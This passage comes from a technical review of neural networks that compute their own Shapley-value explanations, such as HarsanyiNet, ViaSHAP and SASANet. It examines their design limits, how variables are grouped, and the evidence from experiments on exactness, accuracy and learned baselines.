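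### Limits of the design

HarsanyiNet computes Shapley values only for its own outputs, so it cannot explain another network that has already been trained. Training a HarsanyiNet to imitate that network would not solve this, since the two could agree on all real inputs and still have different Shapley values, as in the example. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) lists HarsanyiNet and the earlier ShapNet among methods that need a specialised network structure. The shallow version of ShapNet also computes exact values, but Chen and colleagues report that its interactions can involve only a few variables, usually at most four. The deep version allows larger interactions but does not guarantee exact values.

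Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025) later tried to do without the special structure. In *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, they train a network of any design to produce one number per variable and add those numbers to make its prediction. A penalty during training pushes the numbers towards the network's own Shapley values. The numbers would be exact Shapley values if training found the best possible solution, but it rarely does, so they are usually approximations.

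*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes exact Shapley values for ordinary networks. Its algorithm divides the subsets of variables into groups, calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's output across each group, and splits the groups further until the bounds meet. On tables, it found exact values for up to 25 variables, or about 33 million subsets, with a median time of 316 seconds at that size. It took 34 seconds for an image of a handwritten digit divided into 64 regions, because the network's output was constant across many subsets. That won't always happen, and the algorithm failed to find even tight bounds for three tables with fewer than 60 columns. Still, someone with a small table no longer has to replace the network to get exact values, so HarsanyiNet's remaining advantage there is speed.

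HarsanyiNet's capacity is also limited. The tabular model has three blocks of 100 units, so it can hold at most 300 interactions, while 12 inputs have 4,096 subsets. Chen and colleagues argue that this is enough because the interactions are sparse. They also write that the design does not constrain the interactions, but it does limit their number, though not their size. Since the receptive fields are fixed after training, the model uses the same 300 sets, or fewer if some units share one, for every person in the table. A single OR over nine columns would need 511 AND interactions, more than the model can hold.

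The image model is larger, with ten blocks of 512 channels each on a 16-by-16 grid, but it is more constrained. To save parameters, all channels at one grid location share the same children and therefore the same receptive field, so the model can represent at most 2,560 different interactions among the 256 locations. Each unit's children also come from a small window around its own location, so distant parts of an image can interact only in later blocks.

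Those 256 locations are positions in a feature map, not pixels. The image first passes through a convolutional layer, a pooling layer and a ReLU, and the Harsanyi blocks start from the resulting features. Each input variable is the whole feature vector at one location. Chen and colleagues chose this arrangement because ReLU outputs are never negative, which makes zero a convenient baseline. The Shapley values are exact for these features, but setting a feature vector to zero differs from hiding part of the image, because a black patch can still produce non-zero features and also changes the features at neighbouring locations.

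The gap is wider in the versions for flower photographs and chest X-rays, which take intermediate features of VGG-16, a standard image network, as input. Each feature summarises an area of the image much larger than its cell in the 14-by-14 grid, so a radiologist who lays the Shapley values over an X-ray cannot assume that a bright cell marks the tissue directly beneath it.

Finally, the network treats a variable as absent if its real value is zero. The variable gets no credit, as with any zero baseline, and it also shuts off every unit that depends on it. If $x_2$ in the example falls from 1 towards 0, the output falls towards 8.5. At exactly 0, units $b$ and $c$ switch off and the output drops to 2. The smooth AND operation turns this jump into a steep slope, but the output at 0 is still 2.

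How a table is coded affects what HarsanyiNet can learn. If a bank codes "no previous defaults" as 0, no unit can represent the combination of no defaults and a high income, although one could if the bank reversed the coding. The problem is smaller for image features, because a location counts as absent only if all its channels are zero.

A different baseline would cause the same problem at another value. Learning the baselines, as in the previous section, requires a trained network, but HarsanyiNet needs them before training starts.

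### What counts as one variable

Even with the network and baseline fixed, Shapley values depend on how the analyst groups the inputs. In the worked example, suppose the analyst treats two of the three inputs as a single variable, so that they are either both present or both absent. The network and its output of 10 stay the same.

| Variables | Shapley values |
|---|---|
| $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | 4, 3, 3 |
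| $x_1$, $\{x_2,x_3\}$ | 5, 5 |
| $\{x_1,x_2\}$, $x_3$ | 6, 4 |

Merging $x_2$ and $x_3$ raises the share of $x_1$ from 4 to 5, because unit $c$'s contribution of 6 is now split two ways instead of three. The same choice arises with text, where "raining" can be treated as one word or as two tokens, "rain" and "-ing".

Zhang's group took up this question in later work. Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, define the attribution of a group, or coalition, $S$ as

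$$\varphi(S)=\sum_{T\supseteq S}\frac{|S|}{|T|}\,I(T),$$

where $I(T)$ includes both AND and OR interactions. Only interactions that contain the whole group count, and the group's portion of each is proportional to its size. The members' Shapley values add up to $\varphi(S)$ plus a remainder, which comes from interactions that contain some members of the group but not all. If there are no such interactions, the two agree. The group had the same result in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023).

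In the example, $\varphi$ for $\{x_2,x_3\}$ is $2+4=6$, which equals the sum of the two variables' Shapley values. For $\{x_1,x_2\}$, $\varphi$ is 4, while the Shapley values add up to 7. The difference of 3 is the 2 that $x_1$ contributes alone plus the 1 that $x_2$ gets from its pairing with $x_3$.

But $\varphi$ explains only part of the discrepancy in the table. The ordinary Shapley value of the merged variable $\{x_2,x_3\}$ is 5 instead of 6, even though no interaction splits the pair. This is because the Shapley formula counts a merged variable as one player, while Zheng and colleagues count it as two. $\varphi$ also measures how much a group's members contribute as a unit, not the group's total contribution. By one of its axioms, a group that includes an irrelevant variable gets an attribution of zero, however much the other members matter.

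That makes it more useful for judging a proposed group. Zheng and colleagues offer three scores for this. One, $Q(S)$, is the fraction of the members' total interaction strength that comes from interactions containing the whole group. It is 1 for $\{x_2,x_3\}$ and 0.57 for $\{x_1,x_2\}$, which supports merging $x_2$ with $x_3$ rather than with $x_1$. On networks trained to fit known functions, the average score was 0.948 for groups that the functions never split and 0.013 for groups that never occurred whole.

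They also tested the scores on film reviews. In the language model BERT-large, "mesmerizing performances" scored 0.743, and "rivaling blair", which cuts across the film title "Blair Witch", scored 0.425. The first phrase scored higher, as expected, but two phrases are little evidence, and 0.425 is well above the near-zero scores of the bad groups in the synthetic tests.

Even with these scores, an analyst still has to choose the smallest units. For the reviews, Zheng and colleagues selected ten words by hand. When they applied the method to a Go program, professional players selected the ten stones. Zhang and colleagues still used image patches and text tokens as the variables in 2026. In a HarsanyiNet, the interactions are already known, so scoring a group would take no extra network runs. However, the smallest possible units are the columns or feature locations that enter its first block.

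## How the two methods were tested

Chen and colleagues could check HarsanyiNet against the Shapley formula, which gives a definite answer for any network and baseline. Ren and colleagues had no such standard for baseline values, because nobody knows what value truly represents a pixel's absence. They therefore wrote functions whose correct baselines they specified, and on real images they measured how much interaction strength remained after masking.

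### HarsanyiNet against brute force

Chen and colleagues trained HarsanyiNets on three public tables: Census Income with 12 columns, TV News with 10 and Yeast with 8. They ran each network on all $2^n$ masked versions of a row, applied the original Shapley formula, and compared the results $\phi^*$ with the one-pass values $\phi$. Their error measure is the root mean squared difference per variable, averaged over rows:

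$$\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{\mathbf{x}}\Bigl[\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\,\lVert\phi_{\mathbf{x}}-\phi^*_{\mathbf{x}}\rVert\Bigr]$$

They also applied two fast approximations to the same networks. DeepSHAP uses approximate rules to pass contributions backwards through the layers, and FastSHAP trains a second network to predict the Shapley values.

| Table | HarsanyiNet | FastSHAP | DeepSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
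| Census Income | $2.2\times10^{-8}$ | 0.270 | 0.701 |
| Yeast | $3.4\times10^{-8}$ | 0.467 | 1.311 |
| TV News | $5.7\times10^{-8}$ | 0.526 | 0.758 |

Errors near $10^{-8}$ are about what rounding produces in the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks normally use. The proof guarantees exact agreement, so the test mainly confirms that the code does what the proof assumes. The other two methods may have smaller errors on ordinary networks, because HarsanyiNet's steep AND gates could be unusually hard to approximate.

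Brute force is infeasible for images, so Chen and colleagues randomly picked 12 of each image's 256 feature locations, all in the foreground, and kept the others at their real values. This changes how the network's formula divides each unit's contribution. If a unit covers 40 locations and three are among the 12, each of those three gets a third of the contribution instead of a fortieth. The errors were $1.2\times10^{-7}$ on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and $6.9\times10^{-8}$ on CIFAR-10. This confirms that the units switch off when they should, but it doesn't directly test the division among all 256 locations.

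For whole images, Zhang's team compared HarsanyiNet's values with sampled estimates. On MNIST the difference was 0.017 after 5,000 sampling iterations and 0.012 after 10,000. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 0.007 to 0.004. Doubling the iterations should shrink the sampling error by a factor of about 1.4, and both differences shrank by roughly that much. A sizeable error in HarsanyiNet's own values would have made the differences level off.

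### Accuracy and training cost

Chen and colleagues also compared HarsanyiNet with both versions of ShapNet. The shallow version's Shapley errors were at the level of rounding error too, between $2\times10^{-7}$ and $5\times10^{-7}$.

| Dataset | HarsanyiNet accuracy | Shallow ShapNet accuracy | Deep ShapNet accuracy | Deep ShapNet's Shapley error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.16% | 40.18% | 93.85% | 0.891 |
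| CIFAR-10 | 89.34% | 20.48% | 73.51% | 0.409 |
| Census Income | 84.57% | 84.14% | 84.72% | 0.412 |
| Yeast | 59.91% | 57.17% | 59.70% | 0.127 |
| TV News | 82.20% | 79.72% | 82.46% | 0.239 |

HarsanyiNet's advantage on images is large, even though the researchers trained each ShapNet ten times and reported its best result. The Shapley errors on images are harder to compare because the researchers set every location outside the chosen 12 to zero for the ShapNets but kept those locations at their real values for HarsanyiNet.

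The designs differ much less on tabular data. The shallow ShapNet comes within half a percentage point of HarsanyiNet on Census Income, although its interactions involve at most four variables, so larger interactions evidently add little on that dataset.

ShapNets are weak image classifiers, so beating them doesn't show how much accuracy HarsanyiNet loses compared with conventional networks. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues compare HarsanyiNet's classification accuracy only with that of ShapNets, though standard residual networks passed 90% on that dataset in 2015. They compare HarsanyiNet with conventional networks on two harder datasets. On Flowers-102, a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, HarsanyiNet reached 95.48%, compared with 97.9% for ResNet-50, a standard image network. On COVIDx, a set of chest X-rays, it reached 96.75%, compared with 96.3% for a network built for that task.

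But in both cases HarsanyiNet started from features extracted by a pre-trained VGG-16, and the researchers took the competing figures from other papers. VGG-16 may account for most of HarsanyiNet's performance. A better control would train ordinary layers on the same features, which would show how much the AND units themselves reduce performance.

Each pass through the training data took HarsanyiNet about twice as long as an ordinary network of similar size: 205.0 seconds against 106.7 on CIFAR-10, 243.3 against 127.0 on MNIST, and 5.0 against 1.9 on Census Income. Total training time also depends on how many passes each network needs. However, the network is trained only once, and every later explanation avoids the thousands of runs that sampling would take.

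The paper also reports that HarsanyiNet is slightly more robust than ResNet-18, but the evidence is weak. After an attack that slightly changed each pixel of the CIFAR-10 images, HarsanyiNet classified 13.83% of them correctly and ResNet-18 classified 8.21%. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. The attack also changed HarsanyiNet's Shapley values slightly less than ResNet-18's (1.44 versus 1.50), but the researchers estimated ResNet-18's values by sampling, and noise in those estimates would tend to increase the measured change.

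None of these experiments tests whether the explanations are useful. Chen and colleagues left out common measures of explanation quality, such as how well an attribution map locates the object in a picture, because every method that computes Shapley values exactly would get the same score. They acknowledge that Shapley values do not always score best on these measures.

### Learned baselines on known functions

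Ren and colleagues generated 100 functions of yes-or-no variables, combining products, powers and sigmoids, and specified a baseline of 0 or 1 for each variable. They counted a learned baseline as correct if it was within 0.5 of the specified one. Between 98.06% and 98.70% of the learned baselines were correct, depending on the loss and the starting value. Changing the random seed for training changed the result by about 0.1 percentage points.

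These scores are less impressive than they look, because most of the answers are 0. In the 20 functions printed in an appendix, 0 is the specified baseline for 187 of 217 variables, so a method that always answered 0 would score 86%. Ten functions that other researchers published in 2018 are a harder test. Of their 61 variables with a specified answer, 41 have the low value, so always guessing the low value would score 67%. The method got 53 to 56 right, or 87% to 92%. It clearly finds the baselines that fit its own criterion, but the researchers used the same criterion to specify the answers, so these tests don't show whether those values represent absence.

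They next tested the Shapley values that different baselines produce. In a typical function, $3x_1x_2+5x_3x_4+x_5$ with every input equal to 1, the correct shares are 1.5 each for $x_1$ and $x_2$, 2.5 each for $x_3$ and $x_4$, and 1 for $x_5$. To pass, a computed share had to be within 0.01 of the correct one.

| Replacement for absent variables | Correct Shapley values |
|---|---|
| Optimal baselines | 100% |
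| Zero | 82.88% |
| Marginal distribution, as in SHAP | 81.25% |
| Mean | 72.63% |
| Conditional distribution | 66.00% |
| KernelSHAP | 33.88% |

SHAP is a widely used family of Shapley methods, and KernelSHAP is the member that fits a regression to the outputs on sampled subsets.

The perfect score follows almost automatically, because the researchers derived the correct shares from the optimal baselines. It probably doesn't measure learning. One of the printed functions contains $1.15(x_5-0.91)$, and $x_5$ appears nowhere else in it. The learning method would set the baseline for such a variable to the median, which is 1 in these data, not 0.91. An appendix also describes the winning entry as "the optimal baseline values defined in this paper", which suggests that the researchers used the specified values rather than learned ones. In that case the table measures how often other replacements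 disagree with the paper's definition.

The printed figures for SHAP also look wrong. The same function contains the term $-4.23x_7$, evaluated at $x_7=1$. The paper reports that SHAP gives $x_7$ a share of −0.010 and presents this as evidence that SHAP is unreliable. But $x_7=1$ in 70% of the data, so marginal replacement should give $-4.23\times(1-0.7)=-1.27$. The shares of $x_1$ and $x_3$ are too small by about the same factor, roughly 130, which points to a scaling mistake rather than a fault in SHAP's choice of replacement. The 81.25% means little if the scored comparison contains the same mistake.

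The test on MNIST has a different problem, which is that all the scores are high partly because most pixels play no role in the function being explained, and any fixed baseline gives those pixels a share of zero. For each digit, the researchers built a function, which they call a decision tree, that adds up the pixels that are bright in the average image of that digit. They counted a Shapley value as correct if these pixels shared the function's output equally and all the others got nothing. Learned baselines scored 96.84%, against 93.37% for SHAP's way of replacing pixels, 92.99% for zero and 92.93% for the mean.

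The advantage of learned baselines nearly disappears when the tree's rule also requires the pixel to be bright in the image itself. In an appendix that repeats the test with this rule, learned baselines scored 90.87% and zero baselines 90.86%, a difference of less than a tenth of a pixel per image.

Nor is it clear that equal shares are the right answer. The tree turns its sum into a probability with a sigmoid, but the researchers explain the log-odds of that probability, which undoes the sigmoid. The score is then

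$$v(\mathbf{x})=40\Bigl(\sum_{i\in V}x_i-\beta\Bigr),$$

where $V$ is the set of relevant pixels and $\beta$ is a constant. No two pixels interact in this function, so the Shapley value of a pixel is $40(x_i-b_i)$, whatever the other pixels do. Equal shares would be correct if all the pixels formed a single AND interaction, which is how the paper describes the tree. As a test of accuracy, the experiment therefore carries little weight.

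### Interaction strength on real images

For real images, Ren and colleagues masked random parts of each image and measured how much interaction strength was left:

$$R=\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\frac{\sum_S|I'(S)|-\sum_S|I^{\text{noise}}(S)|}{\sum_S|I(S)|}\right]$$

Here $I$ denotes the interactions in the original image, $I'$ those in the masked image, and $I^{\text{noise}}$ those in white noise, which the researchers treat as an unavoidable background. A lower $R$ is better, because interactions that remain after masking and new ones that masking creates both raise the ratio. The researchers used 20 images from each dataset and divided each image into an 8-by-8 grid.

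| Replacement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned baselines | 0.2185 | 0.1211 |
| Conditional distribution | 0.3780 | 0.4027 |
| Mean | 0.3043 | 0.8042 |
| Blur | 0.4159 | 0.7288 |
| Zero | 1.1736 | 0.6630 |

Learned baselines have the lowest ratio on both datasets, by a wide margin on CIFAR-10. But $R$ measures roughly what the learning method minimises, since the loss targets interactions among few variables and $R$ adds up all interactions. The result shows that minimising this easily computed loss does reduce total interaction strength, which isn't obvious in advance. It gives no independent reason to think that a lower total means the baseline represents a variable's absence.

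The researchers also don't explain which subsets of the grid they used in the calculation. Its 64 squares have about $1.8\times10^{19}$ subsets, far too many to add up. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in their own count of interactions on MNIST by sampling eight regions per image, which gives 256 subsets.

The zero-baseline score on MNIST, $R = 1.17$, is also puzzling. Masking with a fixed baseline can only remove interactions, so the sum after masking can't exceed the sum before it, and $R$ can't be greater than 1. The researchers must have computed the two sums with different reference values or different samples of subsets, and without knowing which, nobody can say exactly what the table compares.

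The other evidence on real data is that the results look plausible. On the income table, learned baselines gave occupation more influence than marital status, which Ren and colleagues call "somewhat consistent with our life experience". On CIFAR-10, attribution maps from learned baselines concentrated on the objects, while those from zero baselines concentrated on the background. These are weak grounds for preferring a baseline, because a network may well rely on marital status or on the background, and a good explanation would then have to show that.

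In a final experiment, they started the baselines from adversarial examples, images changed slightly to fool a network, and then applied the learning method. They counted the method as successful if the learned baselines were closer to the original images than the adversarial examples were.

| Network and data | Distance before learning | Distance after learning |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 2.33 | 0.43 |
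| AlexNet, MNIST | 2.53 | 1.15 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 1.19 | 1.11 |

The distance falls by 82% in the first case, 55% in the second and only 7% in the third. Even the good results are hard to reconcile with the paper's main claim, because baselines that represent missing information should not look like the original digit, which contains all the information the network needs.

### Other networks that explain themselves

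Other researchers have also built networks that produce a prediction and its Shapley values together, with fewer restrictions than HarsanyiNet but weaker guarantees. ViaSHAP, the method by which Alkhatib and colleagues predict with a sum of one number per variable, has a training penalty that compares the output on a masked sample with the sum of the numbers for the variables still present:

$$\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{S}\Bigl[\bigl(v(\mathbf{x}_S)-v(\mathbf{x}_\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(\mathbf{x})\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

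Their proof of exactness assumes that this penalty reaches zero. That can happen only if the output on every masked sample is a plain sum of the variables' shares, which means the network has no interactions. For any other network, the penalty stays above zero and also pushes the network towards simpler functions, while the prediction loss pulls it back towards functions that fit the data.

This compromise often works well in practice. Across 25 tables, the best version of ViaSHAP predicted about as well as XGBoost, a leading method for tabular data, and better than the same network trained without the penalty. The researchers also compared its Shapley values with those from KernelSHAP run to convergence on the same model. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of values are proportional, was 0.97 on the Abalone and Electricity tables but only 0.47 on MC1, a table of software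 defects. A user therefore can't assume the values are accurate on new data without checking them. Up to a point, giving the penalty more weight improved the values without hurting predictions.

In *Towards Faithful Neural Network Intrinsic Interpretation with Shapley Additive Self-Attribution*, Sun, Zhu and Xiong (2023) avoid baseline values. Their network, SASANet, accepts any subset of the variables as input, so absent variables are left out. One part of the network adds the variables one at a time and predicts how much each changes the output. A second part learns each variable's average change over many random orders, which is its Shapley value. These values add up to the final prediction.

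Sun and colleagues train the network to predict the average label among people who share the known values. A feature's absence therefore has roughly the same meaning as in the conditional approach. Their proof of exactness assumes that the network is flexible enough and that training reaches its optimum and samples enough orders.

On an income table, SASANet scored 0.954 on AUC, a standard measure of how well a model ranks cases, against 0.957 for the tree-based method LightGBM. It computed attributions more than 200 times faster than KernelSHAP. Sun and colleagues also removed the five variables that each method ranked highest for each person. Average precision, another measure of predictive performance, fell from 0.686 to 0.361 with SASANet's ranking and to 0.518 with KernelSHAP's. This suggests that the variables SASANet ranked highest matter more to its predictions than those KernelSHAP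 ranked highest, although part of the gap may come from how the two methods treat missing variables.

| Method | Restriction on the network | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarsanyiNet | AND units with fixed receptive fields | Exact after any training | About twice the training time |
| Shallow ShapNet | Interactions among a few variables, usually at most four | Exact after any training | Low accuracy on images and slower predictions |
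| Deep ShapNet | Stacked ShapNet layers | None | Large errors in the tests above |
| ViaSHAP | One output number per variable | Exact if the penalty reaches zero | Masked samples during training |
| SASANet | Must accept any subset of variables | Exact under ideal training | Training on many random orders |
| FastSHAP | None | None in practice | A second network to train |

Neither Alkhatib and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues ran HarsanyiNet in their experiments, so their results don't rank the three designs. HarsanyiNet has the strongest guarantee because its Shapley values are exact even if training goes badly. ViaSHAP can use a standard image network such as ResNet-50 as its core, which makes it easier to adopt where approximate values are good enough.
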